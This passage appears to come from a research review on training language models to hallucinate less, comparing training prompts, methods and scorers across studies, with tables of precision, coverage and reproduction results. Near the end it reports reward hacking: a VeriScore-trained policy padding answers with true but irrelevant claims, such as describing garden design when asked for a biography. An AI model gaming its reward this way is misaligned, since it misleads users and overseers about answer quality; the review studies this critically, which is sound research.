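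With the binary reward, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell by 40% on Biography and 39% on WildHallucinations. Qwen3-4B's fell by 43% on both. The entities in WildHallucinations come from the same collection of conversations as the training prompts, so some may have come up in training. But the gains were about as large on Biography, whose names come from Wikidata, which suggests that overlap wasn't their main cause.

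The improvement on biographies came from making fewer claims. The average number fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, where the prompt told models to say "I don't know" if unsure, the trained 8B policy declined 55% of the questions. This reduced wrong answers by 44 percentage points and correct answers by only two or three. When the researchers made the policy guess, it was as accurate as before training, so training had not erased its knowledge.

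Online training reduced hallucinations much more than offline training here. With VeriScore as the reward, online training cut Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate on Biography by 32%. DPO, the offline method, cut it by 12% when VeriScore was used to rank answers to the same kind of user prompts. Chen and colleagues had found almost no difference in precision between the two methods. If the Qwen3 result is typical, the offline studies of biography training may understate what online training could achieve.

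The two online rewards are harder to compare because their training runs differed in length. Runs with the binary reward typically lasted 2,000 steps, but the researchers stopped the VeriScore runs at 1,000 to limit the damage to other skills. Even so, Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to general instructions, fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with the VeriScore reward and only to 53.9 with the binary one. On WildHallucinations, the two 8B policies were almost equally accurate.

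These gains are also hard to reconcile with *Only Say What You Know*, in which a binary reward left Qwen3-8B's F1 on biographies at about 40. The different measure can't explain the discrepancy, because a policy that keeps its correct claims while halving its total number of claims should also gain on F1. The scorers differed, and the training setups may have too, but neither study shows which difference mattered.

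In Binary RAR, policies trained on users' varied questions improved at describing people and other entities. This is evidence of transfer in the opposite direction from the one that matters most here. The study didn't measure accuracy on users' questions, since both long-answer tests use fixed templates. Its main test with general instructions, AlpacaEval, measured whether a judge liked the answers rather than whether they were true.

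### Accurate answers that leave too much out

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) examined how a strict accuracy reward affects answers beyond their accuracy. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and a Llama-based DeepSeek model online with 2,000 WildChat prompts and 2,000 prompts that came with documents. Their simplest reward was 1 if every factual sentence in the answer had support and 0 otherwise, so unlike Binary RAR, it also penalized claims that were merely unsupported.

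On LongFact, the share of answers with no unsupported sentence rose from 17% to 33% for Qwen and from 22% to 44% for the DeepSeek model, averaged over two judge models. In creative writing, Qwen's win rate against a fixed opponent fell from 21% to 11%, and the DeepSeek model's fell from 5% to 2%. In early runs, the DeepSeek model's answers shrank within a few training steps, so the researchers had to add a penalty for very short ones.

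Wang and colleagues measured omissions with a checklist of points that a good answer to each question should cover. The DeepSeek model's coverage fell on all four factual tests, from an average of 36% to 16%. Qwen's reported fall, from 46% to 33%, is less convincing because about 70% of it comes from one test, biographies written from memory. On that test, untrained Qwen covered 39% of the checklist on average, while every trained version covered less than 5%, even one rewarded only for coverage. This looks more like a difference in scoring than an effect of training. Qwen's coverage held steady on LongFact.

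Qwen's biographies from memory didn't improve either. Under 1% of them were fully supported after training, compared with 10% before. This doesn't contradict the Binary RAR results, because requiring every sentence to be right misses most progress on a hard task. After Binary RAR training, Qwen3-8B wrote about 14 claims per biography, and about 54% of them were right. If each of 14 claims had an independent 54% chance of being right, fewer than one biography in 5,000 would be flawless.

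A softer reward, weighted 0.5 for full support, 0.4 for the checklist and 0.1 for a judge's preference, did better on the mixed demands of user prompts. With it, Qwen's win rate in creative writing rose to 29%, above where it had started, but only 22% of its LongFact answers had full support. Designing a reward for ordinary chatbot use means balancing these two goals. Biography training mostly avoids this trade-off, which is one reason a policy trained only on biographies might do badly on general requests.

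### How well Alpaca-Fact and FactBench stand in for real traffic

Both test sets contain prompts that people wrote, so they represent real users' questions better than LongFact or Biography do. But both are narrow selections. Alpaca-Fact leaves out the 70% of AlpacaEval that FLAME's classifier classified as non-factual, and its contents depend on how that classifier is run. When Amatya and colleagues rebuilt the set with the same classifier, they got 253 prompts instead of 241.

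FactBench is even more selective. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues began with 294,333 distinct prompts and discarded 142,702 that fitted no common topic, to remove niche requests. Later filters left about one in 300 of the original prompts. The filters removed follow-up questions and many vague, personal or highly specific requests, which are common in real conversations. A gain on FactBench is therefore good evidence that a model handles difficult factual questions from users better, but little evidence about the average conversation. Neither test set measures whether training made the model worse at the requests that the filters removed.

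The published test closest to real traffic is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), which reported accuracy on prompts chosen to represent real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. A language model with web access graded the answers, and human checkers agreed with it on 75% of claims. The figures are in a chart published with the card, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

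| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

These answers contained about seven correct claims each, far fewer than the 28 to 37 that the small Llama model averaged on LongFact and hard FactBench prompts. Factuality training may therefore have less to improve in typical chatbot answers than in the long answers from those tests.

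The gain was also smaller on this sample than on the standard tests. With browsing, gpt-5-thinking's hallucination rate was 65% lower than o3's on the ChatGPT prompts, but more than 80% lower on LongFact and biographies. This gap is consistent with standard tests overstating the benefit to users, but it is only suggestive because the grading methods differed. OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models to hallucinate less both with and without browsing, but the card doesn't identify the training prompts, so we can't tell from these results whether training on biographies contributed.

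## Which training prompts produced the broadest gains?

Prompts that cover many subjects have produced gains on the widest range of tests, but it is unclear how much the prompts themselves contributed. The best evidence comes from two studies that changed the training questions while keeping the model, method and scorer the same. In both, training carried over well to new topics when the questions had a similar form, and one found that covering more topics helped more than asking more questions about each. Neither study compared a broad mix of prompts with biographies alone.

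The nearest thing to that comparison is the offline work on different kinds of entity, where biographies had no special advantage as training prompts.

### Nineteen topics out of 38

In *FACTALIGN*, Huang and Chen (2024) trained small models on LongFact-style questions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 30 questions on each of 38 topics. Each was a general question about one specific thing, such as a person, place or company, so the questions resembled biography prompts extended to other kinds of entity. Huang and Chen mixed them with UltraFeedback, a much larger general-purpose preference dataset.

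Their method builds on KTO, the offline method that labels each answer desirable or undesirable, and applies the same idea to single sentences:

1. The model answers each question, and GPT-3.5 splits the answer into claims and checks them against Wikipedia.
2. An answer counts as desirable if its F1@100 is above 0.75.
3. A sentence counts as desirable only if Wikipedia supports every claim in it.
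4. Training makes desirable answers and sentences more likely and undesirable ones less likely, with twice as much weight on the sentence-level part.

In the invented biography of Ilse Varnholt, the first sentence would be desirable and the second undesirable because of the gold medal, even though Varnholt did teach in Copenhagen. DPO would be harder to use here because it would need a better and a worse version of each sentence. Huang and Chen ran the cycle three times, each time with new questions and new answers from the latest model, so the method falls between offline and online training.

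To measure transfer, Google's Gemma 2B was trained on questions about 19 of the 38 topics and tested on all 38. The scores are F1@100.

| Training of Gemma 2B | 19 seen topics | 19 unseen topics |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 61.97 | 61.36 |
| General data | 69.45 | 68.23 |
| Questions on the seen topics | 76.49 | 72.23 |

Training for the model in the last row almost certainly included the general data, since training without it failed badly in a separate test. The model's score rose by 14.5 points on seen topics and 10.9 on unseen ones, so the gain on unseen topics was 75% as large. Much of both gains came from the general data. Compared with training on general data alone, adding the factual questions raised the score by 7.0 points on seen topics and 4.0 on unseen ones, so the gain on unseen topics was 57% as large.

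It's doubtful that accuracy carried over. After all three rounds of training, Gemma's F1@100 on LongFact rose from 61.7 to 86.5, but its precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. The average answer grew from 67 claims to 135, and F1 could have reached 87 from that growth even if precision had stayed at 77.4%. The paper gives no precision for the seen and unseen topics, so the model may mainly have learned to write longer answers on any topic.

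### Factual questions with and without general data

Huang and Chen also removed parts of the training one at a time. Each trained model below had a single round of training.

| Training of Gemma 2B | F1@100 on LongFact | Precision on LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 61.74 | 77.41% |
| Factual questions and general data | 77.10 | 78.44% |
| The same, without sentence labels | 73.12 | 73.27% |
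| General data only | 68.86 | 69.93% |
| Factual questions only | 61.33 | 65.72% |

Without the general data, F1 ended slightly below its starting point and precision fell by almost 12 points. Huang and Chen found that the model had overfitted and often repeated itself. Retraining the model later without that data didn't improve it either.

Training on general data alone raised F1, which the researchers took as a sign that general preferences already include some preference for accuracy. But precision fell by 7.5 points, so the gain came from longer answers. Of these four runs, only the one that combined both kinds of data with sentence labels raised precision, and only by a point.

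The experiment changed several things at once, so it is weaker evidence for mixing in general prompts than it first appears. Removing UltraFeedback made the training set much smaller, and it also removed answers that came from other models and were labeled for general preferences. A larger set of factual questions might have prevented the overfitting just as well. Chen and colleagues trained on factual questions alone without this collapse, although they used a different reward and a policy four times the size of Gemma 2B.

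How researchers reward the general prompts may matter more than whether they include them, and these prompts seem to be useful when the training rewards something other than accuracy on them. When Lin and colleagues rewarded accuracy on all instructions, the win rate fell. FactAlign used general data labeled for overall quality, and scores on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, rose for all three models that Huang and Chen trained.

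The full method also raised the precision of biographies, from 55.0% to 62.8% for Llama 3 8B, from 58.3% to 61.2% for Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini and from 57.0% to 59.8% for Gemma. Gemma's biographies nearly doubled in length, so each contained about 21 unsupported claims after training, up from 12. Llama's result is more convincing because its biographies grew by only a tenth and contained fewer unsupported claims than before.

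### More topics or more questions per topic?

In *MASK-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 8,046 questions, three on each of 2,682 topics. A topic is usually a single entity, such as the hei-tiki, a Māori pendant. They tested the model on 177 questions about other topics and on 183 biographies.

Ordinary DPO also makes the errors in the better answer more likely and the true statements in the worse one less likely. Mask-DPO leaves those sentences out of the loss. The logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its sentences, so the researchers can simply drop some of the terms:

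loss = −log σ(β[d(correct sentences in the better answer) − d(incorrect sentences in the worse answer)])

Here d, σ and β have the same meanings as in ordinary DPO. If the Varnholt biography were the better answer in a pair, training would make its first sentence more likely and mask the one with the medal. If it were the worse answer, training would mask the first sentence and make the second less likely, including the true claim about Copenhagen, so masking by sentence reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

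The researchers used a model called ANAH-v2 to judge each sentence in 32 answers to each question, then built a training pair from the best and worst answers. Because ANAH-v2 also scored the answers to the test questions, they used FActScore as a second measure. The FactTune results in the table come from the researchers' own run of that earlier method on the same Llama model, apparently with the same questions.

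| Llama 3.1 8B | Test questions, ANAH-v2 | Test questions, FActScore | Biographies, FActScore | Supported claims per biography | Unsupported claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.2% | 19.4% | 30.3% | 16.8 | 31.6 |
| FactTune | 56.8% | 22.7% | 38.0% | 15.9 | 24.0 |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% | 39.4% | 12.2 | 15.2 |

The gain on the test questions was 28 points under ANAH-v2, the scorer used in training, but only 6 points under FActScore, so the model had partly learned to produce answers that score well on ANAH-v2. Precision on biographies rose by 9 points under FActScore. Training on questions about many kinds of entities evidently made answers about people more accurate too.

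Most of that transfer didn't depend on masking. FactTune gained 7.7 points on biographies and lost only about one supported claim per biography. Mask-DPO gained 1.4 points more but lost over a quarter of the supported claims.

The researchers then trained on parts of the question set, using either fewer topics with three questions on each or all the topics with fewer questions on each. The table gives ANAH-v2 scores on the test questions.

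| Training questions | Fewer topics, three questions each | All 2,682 topics, fewer questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 65.0% | 69.0% |
| 5,364 | 71.6% | 73.0% |
| 8,046 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

With the same number of questions, training on more topics gave a better score, by 4 points for the smallest set and 1.5 for the middle one. This modest advantage for breadth is a fairer measure than the one Gu and colleagues emphasized, which is that scores rose faster as they added topics than as they added questions. Both of those series end with the same model, and the one that adds topics starts lower, so its scores had to rise faster. In the middle set, the model trained on more topics also wrote fewer correct sentences (444 in total, compared with 518), so some of its advantage came from writing less.

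This result is less clear evidence against biographies than it might seem. Each person would count as a separate topic, so a set of 2,682 biography prompts would be as broad by this measure as the best small set. Such a set would lack variety in the kinds of topic and question, but the experiment didn't vary either of these.

Another experiment by Gu and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of topic. They measured how similar the training topics were to the test topics in Llama's internal representations, then trained one model on the more similar half and another on the less similar half. The more similar half gave 73.4% and the less similar half 68.9%, while two random halves gave 71.1% and 70.6%. The researchers think that a model hallucinates partly because it confuses related topics, and that learning to keep one topic separate therefore also helps with similar ones.

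If that is right, biographies should help most with questions about people and least with topics like tenancy law. But even the farther half raised the score by almost 20 points, 81% of the gain from the nearer half. The effect of distance also nearly disappeared when the researchers measured similarity with another model's representations or compared whole questions instead of topics.

How the researchers produced the answers affected the score far more than which topics they chose. With all 8,046 questions, the score was 77.5% when Llama wrote both answers in each pair and 59.4% when another model wrote them. When Llama wrote the better answers using a reference document, the score fell to 39.4%, below that of the untrained model. The score therefore varied by 38 points with the same questions, compared with a 4-point gain from adding topics.

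### Quiz questions turned into open-ended ones

Datasets of short questions are plentiful, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to turn them into prompts for long answers. They started from TriviaQA, a large set of quiz questions that comes with web search results:

1. They kept questions that MiMo-7B, a model from the phone maker Xiaomi, answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts. These are questions on which the model has partial knowledge.
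2. They discarded questions whose search results were too short to verify an answer or too long to process cheaply.
3. A language model rewrote each remaining question as an open-ended one that the search results could answer in full.
4. During training, only the claim verifier saw the search results.

In the example, a question about who won the 2008 Wimbledon men's final becomes a request to introduce Rafael Nadal and explain his reputation on clay. The rewriting instructions also suggest asking for an introduction to a person or thing, or for major experiences and honours. Some training prompts were therefore probably close to biography prompts.

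The researchers trained MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B online with a version of GRPO. A long answer scored 1 only if the verifier found support for every claim, with small deductions for bad formatting and thin content. The training mix also included the original quiz questions, mathematics problems (a quarter of them unanswerable) and questions about long documents supplied in the prompt. For short questions, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0.

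The results below are for the versions that also had to summarize their reasoning for the verifier. The tests on long answers used 100 prompts each.

| Test | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | MiMo-7B before | MiMo-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, precision | 89.9% | 97.3% | 84.7% | 91.2% |
| LongFact, all claims per answer | 22.6 | 14.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Biographies, precision | 28.7% | 75.7% | 19.1% | 27.2% |
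| Biographies, all claims per answer | 16.6 | 8.0 | 19.7 | 11.3 |
| TriviaQA, correct | 33.7% | 45.4% | 36.5% | 45.9% |
| TriviaQA, wrong | 65.9% | 28.9% | 61.5% | 27.9% |
| SimpleQA, correct | 2.7% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 70.6% | 13.0% | 51.1% | 14.2% |

Precision improved on both kinds of long answer, and the models gave far fewer wrong short answers. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions that was not in the training mix, nearly all the improvement came from the models declining to answer. They got more questions right only on TriviaQA, whose training questions were in the mix.

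Refusals also explain part of the gain on biographies, since Qwen declined about 30% of those prompts. They can't explain all of it, because Qwen's average number of supported claims rose from 4.8 to 6.1 even with the refusals included. MiMo's average fell from 3.8 to 3.1. On LongFact, both models lost more than a quarter of their supported claims.

Qwen's 47-point gain on biographies is the largest in this literature, but it isn't reliable evidence for these prompts. When Wang and colleagues left out the reasoning summary, Qwen reached only 52.2% with the same training data. MiMo did better without the summary, at 32.7%. They didn't remove the training sources one at a time, so the gain could have come from the open-ended questions, the quiz questions or the unanswerable mathematics. They also warned that relying so heavily on TriviaQA may limit how well the training generalizes.

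In one of their experiments, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the test prompts left out this instruction, the model never identified an unanswerable question. It had learned to decline only when told that it could, which is a narrower skill than recognizing the limits of its knowledge. Biography-trained models may have a similar limitation, since they rarely declined to answer prompts about plots or medical terms.

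### Comparing prompts across studies

The table groups the main studies by training prompt. It lists tests on which at least one trained model became more accurate or gave fewer wrong answers, including tests close to the training data.

| Training prompts | Studies | Tests that improved | Weak or negative results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies only | Yuan and colleagues; Tian and colleagues; *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* | Biographies, FAVA, medical questions, plots, medical terms | Short questions got worse; false-premise results were mixed |
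| Model-written factual questions | Chen and colleagues; Liu and Wang; Huang and Chen, with general data | LongFact, Biography, FAVA, Alpaca-Fact, FactBench, FACTORY | Biography usually improved less than LongFact |
| Encyclopaedia-style questions, alone or in a mix | Li and colleagues; Gu and colleagues | Biography, LongWiki, LongFact, FACTORY | Small gains on LongFact; mixed effects on mathematics and coding |
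| User chats and instructions | *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*; Lin and colleagues | Biography, WildHallucinations, Alpaca-Fact, FAVA, PopQA, GPQA | Fewer claims per biography after online training |
| Short-answer question sets | Wen and colleagues; Wang and colleagues, 2025, with rewritten questions | HotpotQA, SQuADv2, TriviaQA, Biography, LongFact | More refusals; no clear rise in correct SimpleQA answers |
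| Reddit questions (ELI5) | *Only Say What You Know* | Alpaca-Fact, Biography, FactBench, FACTORY, FAVA, PopQA, GPQA | Slightly less coverage for most models |

Training on the Reddit questions produced the most consistent gains. GPT-5 selected 5,000 prompts from about 270,000 discussion threads, keeping those that had accurate premises and needed a long factual answer. After supervised training on these prompts, precision rose on all five long-answer tests for all five models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Qwen3-14B. Training on the model-written questions used by Chen and colleagues also improved results on every test, but on only one model. Biographies are the only prompts in the table that led to clear losses on ordinary short questions, and Yuan and colleagues found that adding more biography pairs didn't help.

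Still, the table can't rank the prompts, partly because it includes only gains on tests that researchers ran. Researchers who trained on biographies usually ran only a few tests outside biographies, while those who trained on broad prompts had more reason to test widely. Prompts with longer lists of improved tests may simply have been tested more.

The starting models also ranged from Gemma 2B to Llama-2 70B, and some had much more room to improve than others. Before training, precision on biographies was 19% for MiMo-7B in one study and 86% for Llama-3-8B in another. Part of that gap comes from differences in the scorers and in the people covered by the test sets. Training length ranged from 140 steps for Wang and colleagues to about 2,000 for Binary RAR.

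Most importantly, the studies changed the method and reward along with the prompts. Liu and Wang removed a larger share of errors than Chen and colleagues did with the same questions. In *Only Say What You Know*, online training of Llama 3.1 8B with Chen and colleagues' reward raised average recall from 67.7% to 80.6% but left precision at about 63%. The paper's own method raised precision to 70.4%.

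Recent work has done little to separate these influences. Amatya and colleagues trained five methods on one base model and scored them the same way, but each method kept its own training data and reward. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) varied the amount of data instead of the mix. With a quarter of its training data, Qwen2.5-14B scored 8.40 out of 10 for factuality, compared with 8.86 with all of it. If a quarter of the data is nearly enough, researchers could use small training sets to isolate the effect of the prompts. They could train separate copies of one model on biographies, user questions and model-written questions, with the same amount of data and the same reward each time.

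## Do the gains survive independent reproduction and a change of scorer?

Independent researchers have so far reproduced only some of the gains. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five factuality methods and compared them on one base model. None clearly improved on the untrained model. However, they gave Meta's online method only about a tenth of its original training steps, so their result doesn't refute the published one. Their findings about scoring are harder to dismiss. Changing the scorer often changed precision more than training did, by enough to determine whether the gains seemed to transfer.

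None of the five methods trains on biographies alone, so the study tests the results of training on broader prompts and provides little direct evidence of how well biography training transfers to open-domain questions.

### Five methods in their original setups

Amatya and colleagues first tried to rebuild five methods as their papers described them. These were the Meta method, FLAME, FactAlign, and two methods designed for short questions, KnowRL and FAITH.

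They retrained FLAME at its full size, on Llama-2 70B. The table compares FLAME's advantage over standard training in this retraining with the advantage Lin and colleagues published, in percentage points of precision. The last row is FLAME's win rate against the standard-trained model.

| | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Biography | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| Alpaca-Fact | +7.1 | +2.5 |
| FAVA | +6.0 | −0.6 |
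| Win rate | 51.2% | 37.7% |

In Amatya and colleagues' reproduction, the gain on biographies was about half its original size, and the gain on FAVA disappeared. The biography gain arose partly because standard preference training lowered precision on biographies from 53.9% to 51.6%. FLAME avoided that drop and finished at 54.2%, almost level with standard imitation training alone. The claim that FLAME improves accuracy without reducing helpfulness clearly failed to reproduce. However, Lin and colleagues never released their reward models, so Amatya and colleagues had to substitute others, and they also used a newer judge. With a single run, they couldn't tell how much these changes mattered.

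FactAlign gave the most encouraging result. On 190 LongFact questions, the trained Llama-3-8B that Huang and Chen released had a precision of 73.0%, compared with 67.5% for the model it started from. Its answers had slightly more supported claims (32.4, up from 30.5) and fewer unsupported ones (12.0, down from 14.7). F1@100 rose whether the evidence came from web search (by 2.7 points) or Wikipedia (by 3.1 points). However, this gain is in-domain, because FactAlign trains on LongFact-style questions.

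Rescoring a released model checks the measurement but not the training. When Amatya and colleagues trained Gemma 2B themselves, F1@100 fell from 42.8 to 40.1. They had left out the general-purpose data, so their result agrees with Huang and Chen's finding that training without it failed.

KnowRL shows how abstention can raise measured accuracy even when a model gives fewer correct answers. On a set of 500 SimpleQA questions, its released model correctly answered 5.7% of the questions it attempted, up from 2.0%. However, it declined 93% of the set, up from 10%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. FAITH, by contrast, almost never declined, although its designers meant it to refuse questions beyond its knowledge.

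### One base model and one scorer

For the main comparison, Amatya and colleagues trained all five methods on Llama 3.1 8B and scored them with VeriScore on 495 biography prompts and 253 Alpaca-Fact prompts. They compared each trained model with the untrained one on the same prompts and corrected for multiple comparisons. In the filtered columns below, claims that a language model judged irrelevant to the prompt earn no credit.

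| Training | Biography | Biography, filtered | Alpaca-Fact | Alpaca-Fact, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

The method of Chen and colleagues raised precision by about 20 points on both tests in the original paper. Here, precision fell by 0.9 points on biographies and rose by 0.6 on Alpaca-Fact, and neither change was significant. The method significantly improved only filtered F1@20 on biographies, from 0.325 to 0.342. That comparison could detect a change of 0.017, so a gain as large as the published one would have been obvious.

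FAITH's high precision on biographies is an artifact of how short its biographies are. Their average length fell from 274 words to three after the model was trained on one-word answers to quiz questions.

Training with the Meta method also worsened results on short questions. Wrong answers on SimpleQA rose from 15% to 53% of all questions, because the model attempted many more of them. On TruthfulQA, correct answers fell from 42% to 23%. Nearly all of this damage came from the imitation stage, before reinforcement learning.

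### What a tenth of the training can show

Chen and colleagues trained on about 4,000 prompts, whereas Amatya and colleagues stopped after 400 steps, apparently with one prompt and four new answers per step. In the shorter run, the policy's reward rose only from about 0.70 to 0.72, so the policy had not yet learned much from it. A longer run might have given a different result.

The researchers also trained small adapters, which are extra weights added to a frozen model. They kept the original learning rate, although adapters often need a higher one. They trained each method once, so another run could give somewhat different results. The common comparison left out LongFact, FAVA, FactBench and FACTORY, two of which had shown the largest error reductions under the Meta method.

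The policy may have learned more than the test prompts showed. During those 400 steps, it always used the required format of reasoning followed by an answer. Given bare test questions, it used that format for 83% of biographies but only 60% of Alpaca-Fact prompts. The comparison also put FLAME at a disadvantage, because FLAME depends on a model imitating its own answers, and here Llama 3.1 imitated answers from Llama-2 70B.

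But the short run can't explain everything. In the original paper, imitation training alone raised precision by about ten points on both Biography and Alpaca-Fact. Amatya and colleagues used the released imitation data, but precision after that stage was 35.3% on biographies and 61.6% on Alpaca-Fact, almost the same as before training. The stage clearly changed the model, since it caused most of the damage on short questions. The missing ten-point gain is therefore a real discrepancy, which could come from the adapters, the prompts or the scorer.

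Amatya and colleagues contacted all five teams about differences between the teams' papers and their released materials. By the time they wrote their paper, only the FAITH team had replied, and the others do not seem to have published a response. Chen and colleagues had already acknowledged, in the July 2026 version of their paper, that they had no human validation and that training against VeriScore might teach a model VeriScore's quirks. They tried to reduce this risk by using different models inside VeriScore for training and testing. They have released their code and data, so another team could repeat the full run.

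### Other attempts with the same reward

Two other teams had already trained models with a VeriScore reward as a baseline for their own methods. Their results help show how dependable the gain is, although the teams weren't trying to replicate the Meta study and changed both the prompts and the scorer. The table gives precision on biographies.

| Study | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
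| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 47.1% |
| Amatya and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1% | 34.2% |
| *Only Say What You Know* | Llama 3.1 8B | 41.4% | 44.2% |
| *Only Say What You Know* | Qwen3-8B | 30.7% | 29.7% |
| *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* | Qwen3-8B | 23.8% | 48.3% |

The last row is the best independent evidence that a reward of this kind can make biographies much more accurate. The policy in that row was trained on varied user prompts, and its judged quality on general instructions fell sharply. In the row above, the same model with a similar reward showed no gain. The two studies also had conflicting results for the binary reward.

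The Llama results in *Only Say What You Know* also vary more across tests than their average shows. Precision rose by between 1.5 and 3.1 points on Biography, Alpaca-Fact, FactBench and FAVA, but fell from 58.9% to 50.1% on hard FACTORY questions, where Chen and colleagues had reported their largest gain. A small transfer to most kinds of question seems repeatable with this model, but the large gain on FACTORY does not.

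Even untrained, Llama 3.1 8B scored anywhere from 25.9% to 41.4% on biographies, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

### True claims that don't answer the question

VeriScore does not account for relevance. This showed most clearly when Amatya and colleagues first ran the Meta method and mistakenly left out the reward for relevance. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the policy said it had no information about him and described what garden designers do, mentioning climate, soil and a few famous names. The response earned a reward of 0.93, when the maximum was just under 1. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the policy wrote about the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa instead.

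Including the relevance reward would have made little difference to these scores. It adds at most 0.1, so a long list of true statements on the wrong subject can still outscore a biography of the right person that contains some errors. When Amatya and colleagues reran the training with this reward, the results hardly changed.

Padding an answer with true but irrelevant claims can look exactly like transfer. Suppose a model is asked about the early history of coffee. Before biography training, it makes 20 relevant claims, 10 of them supported. After training, it makes the same 20 claims and adds 20 true ones about how to brew coffee. The share of supported claims rises from 50% to 75%, but the answer contains nothing new about the history of coffee and repeats all 10 unsupported claims.

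| Scoring rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Every supported claim counts | 10/20 = 50% | 30/40 = 75% |
| Irrelevant claims count as unsupported | 10/20 = 50% | 10/40 = 25% |
| Irrelevant claims are ignored | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |

Suppose training directly on such questions would have raised precision to 80%. The share of the gain retained, by the usual rule, is then (75 − 50) / (80 − 50), or 83%, even though nothing has transferred. Reporting the detail level wouldn't reveal this, because the number of supported claims has tripled, and F1@20 also rises, from 0.50 to 0.86. A judge comparing the two answers might notice the padding, which is one reason to report win rates.

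The averages Amatya and colleagues report fit the middle rule, which counts an irrelevant claim in the total but gives it no credit. For the models that wrote long answers, filtering for relevance lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact. Padding therefore seems to inflate precision more on open-ended questions than on biographies, where nearly any fact about the person is relevant.

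For the Meta method, the filter reversed the direction of both results. Without the filter, precision was slightly below the untrained model's on biographies and slightly above it on Alpaca-Fact. With the filter, it was 1.8 points above on biographies and 2.0 points below on Alpaca-Fact. None of these differences was significant, but a researcher could have drawn opposite conclusions about transfer between the tests from the same answers, depending on whether the filter was used.

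Amatya and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, meaning that the policy exploits a flaw in the reward. The reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims, but it's less clear that training made these claims more common. On Alpaca-Fact, irrelevant claims rose from 20% to 25% of supported claims, while on biographies they stayed at about 11% or 12%. About 36% of the trained policy's biographies contained at least one irrelevant claim, which is at the low end of the range for methods that produced long outputs.

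*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* found that its VeriScore-trained policy also drifted towards broad, trivially true statements. The researchers tried rewarding the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, instead of the share it supported, but the policy still learned to add true statements of little relevance.

### Changing the evidence, the judge or K

Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biography claims against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search. The untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, and the other models with long answers also lost about 20 points. A scorer can only confirm claims that its sources cover, and Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web supported.

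Switching the source of evidence also changed the ranking on the same set of biographies. The Meta method moved from just below the untrained model to significantly above it, and FLAME also moved above it. Most biography-only studies used Wikipedia, while many of the broader ones used web search, so their gains aren't directly comparable even when both report precision.

Changing the judge sometimes has less effect. In their study of strict accuracy rewards, Wang and colleagues scored the same LongFact answers with two language models, Gemini and GPT-OSS. The DeepSeek model's share of fully supported answers roughly doubled under both judges, but the measured loss of detail differed more. Claims per answer fell by 30% in Gemini's count, from 21.0 before training to 14.8 after, and by about half in GPT-OSS's, from 31.6 to 16.0.

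Amatya and colleagues showed that the usual choice of K, the median number of claims, depends heavily on which models are in the pool. K for biographies was 5 when the pool included five versions of FAITH, whose answers are very short, and 29 when they scored one model alone. The untrained model's F1 on the same biographies was 0.442 with K = 5 and 0.331 with K = 29.

The choice of K can also change which policy scores higher. If one policy makes 30 claims with 15 supported and another makes 15 with 10 supported, both have full recall at K = 10, and the shorter answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.67. At K = 30, the longer answer scores higher, 0.50 to 0.44. The methods in the reproduction kept almost the same order at every K. However, Amatya and colleagues had fixed K at 20, and the Meta method's only significant gain was no longer significant at K = 23.

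*Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes replacing K with a list of facts retrieved for each question, then measuring how many an answer covers. This should stop a policy from raising its recall score with facts about brewing when the question is about history. The score would still depend on what the search retrieves.

Answer length affects precision even when no target length is set. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that longer answers are less precise, mainly because models run out of facts they can state reliably. Biography-trained models gave shorter answers about medical terms after training, which may explain part of their gain in precision there.

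Some score differences are only noise. Amatya and colleagues ran the claim splitter twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Scoring one model twice on 64 LongFact questions changed its F1@100 by 1.5 points, about as much as some of the transfer gains from biography training.

### How often human checkers agree with VeriScore

Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, 200 from biographies and 100 from Alpaca-Fact, without seeing the automatic labels. They judged whether each claim was relevant and whether the search results supported it. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims.

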